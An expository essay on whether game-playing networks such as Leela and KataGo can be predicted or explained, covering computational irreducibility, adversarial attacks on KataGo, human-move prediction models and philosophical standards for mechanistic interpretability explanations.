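### The arithmetic by hand

Suppose someone works through Leela's 109-million-parameter network on paper, using each parameter in one multiplication and one addition for each of the 64 squares. That is 109 million × 64 × 2, or about 14 billion operations. At one operation per second, nonstop, a single pass through the network would take about 440 years.

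The estimate assumes that each parameter is used exactly once for every square, which is only roughly true. It also leaves out the comparisons between squares in the attention heads, which add about 190 million operations, or six years at one per second. Multiplying two long decimals would take a person longer than the assumed one second. But people could share the work, because most multiplications within a layer don't depend on one another. A thousand people would finish in a little over five months. If the engine also searched 800 positions, one person would need about 350,000 years.

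A laptop can do the 14 billion operations in about a second, but running a copy of the network doesn't require knowing how it works. The pen-and-paper method doesn't either, since the clerks don't need to know that their sums concern chess.

Knowing the mechanism would help someone predict the next move if it let them skip part of the calculation. For example, a person who knew that only a few attention heads matter in a certain kind of position could ignore the others. Understanding would then help prediction by degrees, and we could measure how much by the calculation it saves and the number of predictions that go wrong as a result. The 440 years are a serious obstacle only if no much shorter calculation gives the same move.

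### Whether a shortcut exists

In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced the term computational irreducibility for processes whose outcome nobody can find faster than by going through every step. His best-known examples are rows of black and white cells that a fixed rule updates repeatedly. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. If we start with a single black cell, the rule reproduces the pattern of odd numbers in Pascal's triangle, so we can describe row 1,024 without drawing the earlier rows. It has only two black cells, one on each side of the starting cell's position and 1,024 places from it.

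Rule 30 looks hardly more complicated. A cell becomes black if its left neighbour was black and both the cell itself and its right neighbour were white, or if its left neighbour was white and at least one of the other two was black. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for Rule 30's middle column, and in 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether one exists.

The philosopher Mark Bedau used a similar idea in 1997 to define weak emergence. A large-scale property is weakly emergent if it follows from a system's small-scale rules and starting conditions but can be derived only by simulation. In the Game of Life, another system of cells with fixed rules, people know how to predict only some patterns without simulating them. A five-cell pattern called a glider moves one square diagonally every four steps, so anyone can calculate where it will be after four million steps without running them.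 The R-pentomino, which also has five cells, settles down after 1,103 steps, which people discovered by running it.

Mathematicians have proved parts of this. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns showed in 1965 that some problems need at least a certain amount of computing time, whatever method is used. Matthew Cook proved that a related rule, Rule 110, can carry out any computation if it starts from a suitable row, so no general method can answer every question about its long-run behaviour. But Wolfram's broader claim, that nearly all systems whose behaviour is not obviously simple are irreducible, remains a conjecture.

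These proofs concern processes that can run for any number of steps or problems that can grow without limit, but Leela's network always has 15 layers and its input is always a board of 64 squares. Because chess has a finite number of positions, a big enough table could list the network's move in each one, and looking up a move would take almost no calculation. A claim that no shortcut exists therefore has to mean that no method is both small and quick.

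Very little has been proved about how much computation it takes to find the network's move. In 1949 Shannon showed by a counting argument that most functions require enormous circuits, but not which ones. For specific functions that computers can evaluate quickly, the best known lower bound on circuit size is only a little over three logic gates per bit of input. A chess board fits into 256 bits, so such a bound would come to about 800 gates, far below the network's billions of operations. Even this bound applies to specially constructed functions, and nobody has proved anything like it for Leela.

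A similar gap weakens the argument in Yampolskiy's *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He argues that an explanation of a network's decision must either leave something out, and so be inaccurate, or include everything, and so be "just a copy" of the network. To show that a shorter exact explanation may not exist, he points out that no method can shorten every string of digits without losing information. There are eight strings of three bits but only seven shorter ones, counting the empty string, so at least one of the eight can't be shortened. This proves that some strings are incompressible, but not that a trained network's weights are among them. The network that adds numbers had a short description despite its 200,000 weights.

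At least some of Leela's moves can also be predicted without running the network. The BT4 network that Lin and colleagues traced solves 99.6 per cent of mate-in-one puzzles, so a prediction that it will play the mate in those positions is nearly always right. Other positions may have no such rule. Irreducibility is therefore a reasonable conjecture about some of the network's moves, but it can't be true of all of them.

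### Predicting a stronger player

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, has an argument that does not depend on the length of the calculation. In essays from 2008 and later, he argues that anyone who could say exactly where a stronger chess player will move would play at least as well. The steps are as follows:

1. Suppose a person at the board can always name the engine's next move.
2. In a game of their own, that person can ask what the engine would do and play that move.
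3. They will then make the same moves as the engine and play just as well.
4. No human plays as well as the best engines, so no human can always name their next move.

Yudkowsky's argument is valid, but its conclusion applies only to people who predict every move correctly. Someone who forecasts 90 per cent of the engine's moves will be wrong about four times on average in a 40-move game and, if the errors are independent, has a 1.5 per cent chance of getting every move right. A single blunder can lose a game, so this person might still play far worse than the engine. The argument therefore does not show how close to perfect a weaker player's forecasts can come, or whether knowing the mechanism could improve them.

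The condition "at the board" also matters, because someone who needs a month of calculation for each forecast does not have to be good at ordinary chess. A method that people could use during a game would make them stronger players, as Schut and colleagues hoped when they showed AlphaZero's lines to grandmasters.

Even someone who plays as well as the engine may not be able to predict its next move, because good players often have several sound moves to choose from. Of the AlphaZero networks that McGrath and colleagues trained, two answered the Ruy Lopez with a pawn move and two with a knight move. Predicting one network's move from another's would often have been wrong, and the error would not have meant that either was a weaker player.

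The argument also applies to endgame tables, whose workings are fully understood. Predicting the next move is difficult because of the gap in skill between human and machine, and it would remain difficult even if researchers labeled every feature in Leela.

Yudkowsky adds that a weaker player can still predict the result. He imagines an opponent that chooses each move at random, using the probabilities he would assign to Kasparov's moves. Even if those probabilities were perfectly calibrated, so that moves he rates at 20 per cent occur a fifth of the time, he would expect Kasparov to win and the random player to lose. This is because Kasparov picks the good moves from among those Yudkowsky considers possible, while the random player sometimes picks bad ones. Believing that Kasparov is skilled therefore means expecting his moves to lead to a win, even without knowing what they will be.

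### Expecting the best move

In 1971, the philosopher Daniel Dennett used a chess-playing computer to introduce three ways of predicting behavior, which he later made famous as "stances". In the physical stance, we predict the machine's moves from its physical state and the laws of nature. In the design stance, we predict them from how its program works, assuming that nothing malfunctions. In the intentional stance, we treat the machine as a rational player that wants to win, work out the best move and expect it to play that.

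Dennett thought that the best chess computers of his day were already too complicated for anyone, even their designers, to predict from the physical or design stance. In his view, a human opponent would do better to treat the computer as a rational player. The opponent can do this without knowing how the computer works, and it succeeds most easily when the best move is obvious, such as a recapture.

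Someone who knows Leela's weights could try something close to the physical stance, but it would take 440 years per move. The research on look-ahead supplies a small part of what the design stance would need. But the design stance works best when a designer gave each part a purpose, and nobody designed Leela's attention heads to carry information about the third move.

The rule "expect the mate" belongs to the intentional stance, and it becomes less accurate as the mates get longer. BT4 solves 70.7 per cent of mates in five. A player who could find every such mate and always expected BT4 to play it would mispredict at least one move in nearly three puzzles out of ten, despite being better at these puzzles than the network. Knowing the network's design could help predict when it will miss the best move, but the work on forgotten puzzles has not yet produced such a forecast.

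### Knowing what a Go program knows

In 2021 Daniel Filan challenged readers of an online forum to know everything that the best Go program knows about Go. In Go, two players place stones on a grid and try to surround territory. The best public program at the time was KataGo, which trains mainly by playing itself and combines a network with a search, much as AlphaZero does. The challenge applied to whichever program was currently the best, though Filan offered a "silver medal" for understanding a former best program.

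He gave two signs of success. A person should be able to write a new program that plays like the original without copying its numbers. They should also be able to predict, without running the original, how it would respond to an unfamiliar strategy, such as an opponent who copies its moves.

Much of the discussion was about what "know" should mean. One commenter suggested that part of the program's knowledge might be a weighted sum of 20,000 board features that happens to predict the winner. Nobody could shorten such a sum, and it was unclear whether reading it would count as understanding. Others asked whether a system that could answer any question about the program's knowledge would be enough, even if no person held all the answers at once. By that standard, endgame tables are easy to understand, because each entry answers a question such as "Does White win here?"

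Another commenter proposed scoring people on their forecasts of the program's moves. The score would be the squared difference between the probability a person gives a move and the outcome, counted as 1 if the program plays it and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives 70 per cent to a move that the program then plays scores 0.3², or 0.09, and a perfect forecast scores 0. To try to rule out cheating, the commenter would bar people from running a second copy of the program, tracing its code by hand or choosing only positions in which every Go program plays the same move. The commenter would eventually bar all automation too, because any device that forecasts the moves accurately is itself a Go program.

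The commenter's alternative was to let people train with any computer help they liked and then test them unaided on random positions. Passing this test would be even harder than playing as well as the program, because the forecaster would also have to match its choice between equally good moves. The commenter thought both versions were too strict to be useful.

Filan had a less strict test in mind. He wanted people to have true beliefs about what the program knew, and he would have let them use a program they had written themselves, as long as it was not just a copy of the original. He also said he would accept an inexact account of the program's response to a given strategy if it captured the relevant details. This is a better test of understanding than exact forecasts because it allows for mistakes about quiet moves of equal value and covers situations in which the program's past games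 are a poor guide.

### Predicting people without explaining them

Networks can also predict chess moves well when nobody has an explanation for the predictions. MAIA-3, which Monroe and colleagues trained on games between people on Lichess, predicts a player's move from the current position, the seven positions before it and both players' ratings. Its first choice was right in 57.1 per cent of 884,049 test positions. The researchers left out the first ten moves of each game, which are easy to memorise, and everything after a player's clock fell below 30 seconds.

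Earlier systems in the series scored 51.6 and 52.0 per cent on the same test, and GPT-3.5, a general language model, scored 53.7. A version of MAIA-3 with 5 million parameters, about a sixteenth of the larger model's 79 million, still scored 55.4 per cent, so it kept most of the larger model's accuracy.

The latest results come from *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026), which gave a similar network the players' remaining time and the pace of their recent moves. On newer games filtered in the same way, the network predicted the player's move correctly 57.88 per cent of the time, against 57.46 per cent for MAIA-3. On the full test set, which included very fast games and moves made in a hurry, the figures were 56.79 and 55.45 per cent. The lead was largest, at 4.9 percentage points, when a player had less than 5 per cent of the starting time left.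 The lead nearly disappeared when the network received time information from unrelated positions.

Dziwniel and Lu also changed the clock while keeping the position the same. People who were very short of time blundered on 11.6 per cent of moves. In those positions, a smaller version of the network blundered on 11.4 per cent of moves when given the true clock, and on 9.0 per cent when the clock showed a comfortable amount of time. The network had learned how time pressure affects the rate of mistakes, but this doesn't explain what goes wrong in a hurried player's thinking.

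In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) removed each of a MAIA-3 network's 128 attention heads in turn, at rating settings from 700 to 2500. At higher settings, the heads that affected a move tended to lie deeper in the network. Their average position shifted by 0.88 of a layer for knight moves that attack the king and queen together, and by 0.2 to 0.3 of a layer for blunders, even though blunders became less likely. This shows roughly where the network handles a move, but not the steps it uses, and still less why a person plays the move.

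Accurate forecasts are therefore weak evidence of understanding. A researcher who trained a similar network on Leela's moves might predict them better than any person can, yet not learn what a single feature means. Moves can also be hard to predict for reasons other than a gap in skill. Many of the players MAIA-3 models are amateurs, and a grandmaster who knew the best move in every position would still have to guess their mistakes.

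### KataGo's losses

The other limit is on our ability to predict who will win. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary network to beat KataGo by having it play thousands of games against a fixed version of KataGo. During its search, the adversary could query KataGo's network to estimate its replies, but it had no access to the weights.

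The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

A new adversary found a different weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then captured the ring by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo didn't defend the ring in time. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

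The adversary lost to amateurs, who would have had no chance against KataGo in an ordinary game. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's method from its games and used it unaided to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program. The expert even won after giving KataGo a head start of nine stones.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, apart from a few games against KataGo without search, but it won again after further training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. One was nine rounds in which KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other. The other was a new Go program built on a vision transformer,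 whose attention links distant parts of the board directly, whereas KataGo's usual convolutional network mostly combines information from neighbouring points.

The table gives the results for the ring attack. A visit is one step of the search, and KataGo plays at a superhuman level with far fewer than 4,096 visits. The Tseng group trained new adversaries for the defences they tested, and *Beyond the Board* adds the figure for the December 2023 network with more search.

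| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The figure for 10 million visits comes from only 50 games, so it is less certain than the 97.3 per cent, which comes from 1,000. The defences did make attacks harder to find and increased the compute required, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without a ring, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. It won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, though it worked less well against deeper search.

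To look for the cause of the ring failure in KataGo, Wang and colleagues compared its activations on two boards that differed by one stone, so that the ring was complete on one and broken on the other. A few groups of activations in layer 26 differed strongly, while earlier layers showed no comparable pattern. Training against the attack changed the same activations in a similar way. These results suggest where to look for the mechanism, but the researchers left identifying it to further work.

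*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* attributes a more specific theory to David Wu, KataGo's creator. A group's safety depends partly on its liberties, the empty points next to it. Wu suggests that the network learned a way of counting them that works when the stones form a line or a branching tree but fails when they form a loop. For example, each part of the group might add its own liberties to a total from its neighbours and pass the result on. In a loop, the total could come back to where it started, so the network would count the same liberties again and overestimate the group's safety.

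The essay's author doubts that this fully explains the failure, because KataGo can solve simpler problems involving liberties inside a group. The vision transformer's losses are also evidence against a version of the theory that blames the convolutional design. Tseng and colleagues think self-play training is a more likely cause, since a program that plays only itself may seldom see such rings. That could explain why training failed to correct the mistake, but not what the network computes when it makes it. The study of KataGo's internals has so far located part of the failure without explaining it. To test Wu's theory, researchers could look for the liberty count in the activations, correct it and see whether KataGo then defends the ring.

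Filan had asked for people who could say how a Go program would respond to an unfamiliar strategy, and the ring attack was one. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before, although many players had used KataGo for years. An adversary found it by playing against KataGo, and nobody had to understand the network. KataGo's strength is still a good reason to expect it to beat ordinary opponents, but that expectation is based on games against players who did not use this strategy. Someone who has studied the adversary's games can now predict that an undefended KataGo will misjudge a ring, and may be more confident of that than of its next move in a normal game.

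## What counts as an adequate explanation

The philosopher Carl Gustav Hempel held that a good explanation of an event could also have served to predict it. Research on Leela has partly explained some of its moves, but nobody could have predicted those moves from the explanations, so Hempel would have called them inadequate. A model can also predict moves without anyone being able to explain them, as MAIA-3 does for many moves.

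### Explanation as prediction

In 1948 Hempel and Paul Oppenheim described an explanation as a sound argument that leads from general laws and particular facts to the event. For example, a balloon swells because someone heated the gas inside it, and all gases expand when heated at constant pressure. The law can't be a mere coincidence, like the example in *Evaluating Explanations* of a school board whose members all happen to be bald. Anyone who knew the law about gases and the fact about the heating could have predicted that the balloon would swell. Hempel and Oppenheim thought that every fully adequate explanation could have been used to predict the event in this way.

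Hempel later defended the claim that every adequate explanation could serve as a prediction, but left open the converse, that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. Critics produced counterexamples to both.

Michael Scriven's counterexample to the original claim was paresis, a brain disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis. Most of them never get it. If a patient does, the syphilis seems to explain it, yet a doctor who knew about the syphilis would have predicted that the patient would not develop paresis. Hempel replied that syphilis alone is not an adequate explanation, because it doesn't account for why this patient developed paresis when most others did not.

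The converse, that whatever predicts something also explains it, is more clearly false. A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't explain it, since a drop in air pressure causes both. Similarly, we can calculate a flagpole's height from its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall.

In one position, BT4 could have given mate by taking on h7 with the queen, but it captured a pawn on g7 instead. Anyone with the position, the weights and enough time could deduce this move, so the full calculation meets Hempel's condition, as it would for every move BT4 makes. But the calculation would not help us understand why the network missed the mate.

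A shorter explanation fails the condition. Lin and colleagues found that White's pawn on g2, which protects the queen, somehow leads BT4 away from the mate. Someone who knew this in advance would still have predicted that BT4 would play the mate, because it finds nearly all mates in one, presumably including many in which a pawn protects the queen. The pawn is like the syphilis in Scriven's example. Hempel could again reply that the explanation is incomplete until it specifies what distinguishes this position from the others. That is a sensible goal for research, but as a minimum standard it would exclude nearly everything anyone has learned about Leela's moves.

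### What would have happened otherwise

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward proposed a different test. An explanation should let us work out what would have happened if things had been different, by describing a relation that continues to hold when someone intervenes to change the cause. Raising a flagpole lengthens its shadow, so the pole's height explains the shadow's length. Waiting until evening also lengthens the shadow but doesn't change the pole, so the explanation doesn't run the other way. Likewise, a barometer's reading doesn't explain a storm, because pushing the needle down doesn't bring one on.

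A probe can show that a network's activations contain some information, but not that the network uses it. An ablation or a patch tests this by changing the activations and measuring whether the output changes.

By Woodward's standard, the pawn on g2 helps explain BT4's move. When Lin and colleagues removed it, the mating move became the network's clear first choice. So we know what BT4 would have played without the pawn, even though we could not have predicted its actual move. But Woodward considers an explanation better if it answers more questions about what would have happened under different conditions, and this one answers few. We can't tell from it what BT4 would have done if a different piece had protected the queen, or if the king had stood elsewhere.

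Interventions can also fail to reveal a cause that has a backup, which may be why blocking three of the features that carry the bishop's protection of h7 had so little effect. Woodward's approach allows for this, because we can hold the backups fixed while changing the cause. But in a network, researchers would first have to find all the backups.

### Four conditions for explaining a network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapt ideas like these to neural networks. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained networks produce their outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define its explanations as model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

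A *model-level* explanation covers only the network, not the larger program that uses it. In chess, this excludes the search. In the forgotten puzzles, for example, Leela's last layer often helps to push the winning move out of first place. That explains the network's choice at the model level, but it would mislead readers about what the full engine plays, because with enough search the engine solves nearly all of those puzzles. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge this limit and call the field's focus on networks instead of whole systems a historical accident.

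*Ontic* means that the explanation refers to things that really exist in the network. The attention head L12H12 qualifies. A feature labelled "rook attack" qualifies only if its activation really represents a rook attack. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests of representation from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding: the activation must carry the information, the network must use that information, and an experimenter must be able to make the network misrepresent the board by changing the activation. Lin and colleagues came close to meeting the last test when they copied a rook feature to h7, where the rook's path was blocked, and BT4 became less likely to play the mate.

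Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Varma and colleagues' account of grokking as an explanation that is not ontic, because it depends on a hypothetical measure of how efficient different parts of the network are. Yet the account correctly predicted "ungrokking" before anyone had observed it. An explanation can therefore pass a demanding predictive test without being ontic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not deny that such explanations are useful, but place them outside mechanistic interpretability.

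*Causal-mechanistic* means that the explanation follows the process step by step from cause to effect, without gaps. A correlation between a feature and a move is not enough, and neither is a purpose, such as "the king castled to reach safety". Applied strictly, this condition rules out every published explanation of a Leela move. Even the most detailed one, which traces pathways in BT4, omits most of the active features and cannot account for most of the pawn's effect. The condition is therefore more useful as a direction for research than as a pass-or-fail test.

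An explanation is *falsifiable* if it makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong. This requirement keeps part of Hempel's link between explaining and predicting. The explanation must predict something, such as the effect of an untried ablation, but it doesn't have to predict the move it explains.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two meanings of "faithful". An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the activations in each layer. "Add the numbers and take the remainder" is behaviourally but not explanatorily faithful to the network that adds.

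### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

None of this helps if people cannot understand the network's concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept "alien" if it influences a network's output but people cannot understand it even with good explanations. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that such concepts are rare or unimportant. The strong form is that people can understand everything that matters to the behaviour of a suitable class of systems that have learned general methods, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it.

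Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue for the principle, and they leave others to define the class. Until someone does, the principle will be hard to test, because a defender could say that any network nobody understands lies outside the class. They do argue that the field needs the weak form to be true, since researchers cannot explain a network if they cannot understand most of its important concepts.

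The strong form allows people plenty of time, memory aids and other tools, so it could be true even if nobody at a chessboard can ever use Leela's mechanism to predict its next move. It conflicts more directly with the claim about features, but only if that claim means people could never learn what the features represent. The still unexplained late-layer factors in AlphaZero are compatible with either view.

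### A list of virtues

Several explanations may meet the four conditions, so *Evaluating Explanations*, by the same two philosophers, lists properties that make one better than another. They take them from four traditions in the philosophy of science. In plain words, the main ones are:

| Virtue | An explanation has it to the extent that |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | the observations are probable if the explanation is true |
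| Precision | it makes a few results much more likely than the rest |
| Prior probability | it is plausible given what we already know |
| Descriptiveness and power | it accounts for single observations |
| Co-explanation and unification | it connects several observations |
| Consistency | it contains no contradiction |
| Simplicity | it involves few things, or has a short description |
| Fruitfulness | it fits observations made after someone proposed it |
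| Falsifiability | its predictions could fail |
| Being hard to vary | small changes to it make it worse |
| Lawfulness | it relies on general principles |

The philosophers give most of these a formula. Co-explanation, for example, compares the probability of all the observations together with the product of their separate probabilities:

co-explanation = log [ P(all observations) / (P(first) × P(second) × …) ]

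Suppose an account of Leela's caution assigns a 50 per cent chance that the network will refuse a sacrifice in one puzzle, and the same chance in another. If the refusals were independent, Leela would refuse both sacrifices 25 per cent of the time. If the account instead assigns a 40 per cent chance to Leela refusing both, the ratio of 40 to 25 is 1.6 and its logarithm is positive, which means the account connects the two refusals instead of only describing each.

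An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit improves its score:

score = log(accuracy) − complexity

Suppose an explanation takes 100 bits to write down and gives the observations a probability of 2^−50. Its score is the base-2 logarithm of that probability minus its length in bits, or −50 − 100 = −150. A researcher then adds a 20-bit exception to cover some awkward positions, which raises the probability to 2^−40. The fit improves by 10 bits, but the explanation is 20 bits longer, so the score falls to −160.

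*Evaluating Explanations* gives the most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary when two valid explanations compete. It finds that interpretability research often neglects simplicity, unification and general principles. Unification is difficult in the Leela studies because the importance of attention head L12H12 depends on the pattern of moves, so an explanation of one puzzle may be little help in explaining the next.

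### Faithfulness and complexity in one measure

A long list of virtues leaves open how much of one to give up for another. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, reduce the choice to two quantities. They imagine sending someone an explanation of a network, followed by the corrections needed to recover what the network actually does:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections

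The first term is the explanation's complexity. The second measures how unfaithful it is, since a more faithful explanation needs fewer corrections. Gauderis and colleagues set a minimum level of faithfulness and choose the least complex explanation that reaches it, rather than minimizing the total.

For instance, suppose explanation A takes 1,000 bits plus 5,000 bits of corrections, and B takes 4,000 bits plus 500 bits of corrections. B has the smaller total. But someone who can tolerate 6,000 bits of corrections is better off with A, because it is shorter before corrections, while someone who can tolerate only 1,000 has to use B. The right explanation therefore depends on how much error its user can accept.

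Gauderis and colleagues require that a person could reconstruct each part of the network from its explanation, within a chosen margin. If they counted only errors in the output, an explanation could pass even if it reached the right answers by the wrong steps. The label "rook head" would fail their test because it leaves out what the head sends between squares.

Complexity for a human reader is the hardest quantity to measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that compressing a file makes it shorter without making it easier to understand. Gauderis and colleagues address this by splitting complexity into the length of the network's description, which a computer can calculate, and the difficulty of relating its parts to human concepts, which depends on the reader. They show that shortening the description is guaranteed to help if shorter descriptions are also easier to interpret. That condition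 cannot be assumed, because experts could not make sense of Quinlan's decision trees for chess endings, even though the trees were short and correct.

### Many explanations for one small network

All these standards are harder to apply because more than one explanation can satisfy them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on networks small enough to examine completely. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

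There are several ways to compute XOR. One procedure checks whether at least one input is true, then whether both are. Another checks whether the first input is true and the second false, or the reverse. These procedures always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps.

Méloux and colleagues looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that could compute XOR with the rest removed, and found 85 that made no mistakes. They then looked for ways to label every unit in each circuit with a logical operation that fitted its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 complete sets of labels each, or about 45,500 in total.

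The same network can be labeled in many ways because someone has to decide which activations count as "true". Suppose a unit's activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when one is true and 1 when both are. The unit computes "at least one is true" if we set the threshold at 0.25, and "both are true" if we set it at 0.75. The labels for later units then have to fit the threshold we chose.

The researchers also started with two procedures for XOR and looked for them in the network. They replaced the activations that supposedly stored an intermediate result with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as the procedure required. Both procedures passed every check, and there were 159 ways of locating them in the network.

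Larger networks made the problem worse. The median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training one network on several logical operations reduced the number, at least up to four operations. Leela's network is much wider and trained on a much richer task, so we cannot infer from these trends how many explanations would fit it. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 circuits in its final layers alone.

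Researchers could probably rule out some of these circuits by checking whether the network fails when each is removed, since a circuit that can compute XOR on its own is not necessarily the one the whole network uses. Méloux and colleagues recommend stricter tests along these lines, but they doubt that choosing the simplest circuit would be enough. The problem also arises outside artificial searches. *Evaluating Explanations* mentions two research groups that studied the same algorithmic task and proposed incompatible mechanisms, much as others have disagreed over the Clock and the Pizza.

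### Whether we need a single explanation

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that several explanations are acceptable if each helps people predict or control the network. They compare this to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that use different quantities but give the same predictions.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether networks have one true set of parts. A biologist may treat a neuron's firing as a single event, or explain it by the opening and closing of channels in the cell. Neither level is the real one, and which one to use depends on what the biologist wants to find out. Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing a network into parts by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

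This is a good reply to worries about feature splitting, because one broad feature for rook attacks and ten narrower ones can all be correct descriptions at different levels of detail. It is less convincing for XOR, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations with the same aim and level of detail. If one explanation labels a unit "at least one" and another labels it "both", the explanations conflict. We could say that the unit has no meaning beyond its activations and that both labels are conveniences, but then we would have to give up Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that each network has a unique ideal explanation for researchers to uncover.

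The look-ahead results depend little on this dispute, because cutting the connection in L12H12 has the same effect whatever we call the information it carries. The dispute matters more for whether Leela calculates future moves or recognises detailed patterns, since the experiments so far fit both descriptions.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

Another objection concerns causal abstraction, a method for finding a procedure inside a network. Researchers start with a proposed algorithm and learn a reversible translation between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. To test the match, they replace the part of the activations that supposedly stores a variable with the corresponding part from another input. The swap counts as a success if the network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts.

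Most researchers use only linear translations, in which each variable corresponds to one or more directions in the activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this limit, under certain assumptions, for any algorithm and any network that perform the same task, some translation matches the two perfectly. The main assumptions are that every layer preserves enough information to identify the input and can still lead to any possible output, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps.

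Since the activations identify the input, the translation can look up the value that the algorithm's variable should have. After a swap, it can supply activations that make the rest of the network give the required answer. The translation itself then computes the algorithm, so the match is no evidence of how the network reaches its answers.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They gave language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible translation, every swap succeeded even in untrained models with random weights. Sutter and colleagues could also match the algorithm to two of the smaller models that still could not do the task after training.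 With a linear translation, the match was nearly perfect only in a trained model that could do the task.

They report an important limit to their result. The success rate was low when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. A codebook can't translate entries it lacks, so testing on new cases can expose some false matches. But the same translations succeeded on new sentences with familiar names, so the new cases have to differ from the training cases in the right way to expose a false match.

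Allowing only linear translations could hide real mechanisms, because small networks trained to repeat sequences store variables in non-linear forms. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes, however, that nobody has yet found a variable stored this way in a pretrained large language model. The paper concludes that the translations we allow should depend on what we want an explanation for.

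Linear translations can also go wrong. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some connect unrelated features in ways that imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one task, the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even an exact match under interventions does not show where in the network each variable is stored.

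The best evidence about Leela does not depend on a learned translation, because Jenner and colleagues simply replaced all the activations for the square h4 with those from another board. Their probe for the third move was learned, but it performed badly on a network with random weights. The objection is more serious for future attempts to show that Leela runs a particular algorithm, such as a small search. Researchers would need to test the same translation on a random network and on unfamiliar types of position before trusting a match.

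### Reasons for a move and causes of a choice

A player who asks why an engine chose a move may only want to know why the move is good. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) try to answer that question for moves that Stockfish 18 prefers. They look for motifs, which are properties that a position either has or lacks, such as a restricted enemy piece or a dangerous passed pawn.

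One test of an explanation uses Stockfish to continue the game from its best move and from a weaker one. A good explanation names a motif that is present on boards where the best move has preserved an advantage. The motif should be absent on boards that follow the weaker move, and on boards where the player began with the best move but later lost the advantage through a mistake. A motif such as "Black has a pawn on d6" can meet the first two conditions by accident and fail the third. The score is the lowest accuracy on the three groups, each with eight unseen boards.

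Language models did badly when asked for motifs directly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.1 per cent over 100 positions. Press and Golubev then had each model propose motifs, and kept only those that were more common in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones. For each move, they used a fixed formula to pick the motifs that best combined this general usefulness with fit to the example boards. Fable 5's average rose to 29.6 per cent, the highest of the eight models.

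That is still low, since tossing a coin for every board would average about 35 per cent. The worst of three groups of eight tosses usually has about three correct. Real motifs tend to give the same answer on similar boards, so some score very well and many score zero. Fifteen titled players preferred the new explanations in 59.9 per cent of their choices, but the margin of error included an even split. There is better evidence that the score measures something useful, since collections of motifs with higher scores agreed with Stockfish more often about which continuation was better.

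Press and Golubev say that their score does not measure whether an explanation reproduces the engine's internal reasoning. A motif might be an excellent reason for a move even if Stockfish found the move in a completely different way. Similarly, Philidor's trick explains why a move in Thompson's endgame table works, although the program that filled the table did not use that idea.

An earlier method probes Leela's activations to choose chess concepts, then has a language model write a commentary about them. When tested, it scored 5.1 per cent. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a model had to turn each commentary into code and failed translations scored zero. Even so, using information from inside a network does not automatically produce a better lesson.

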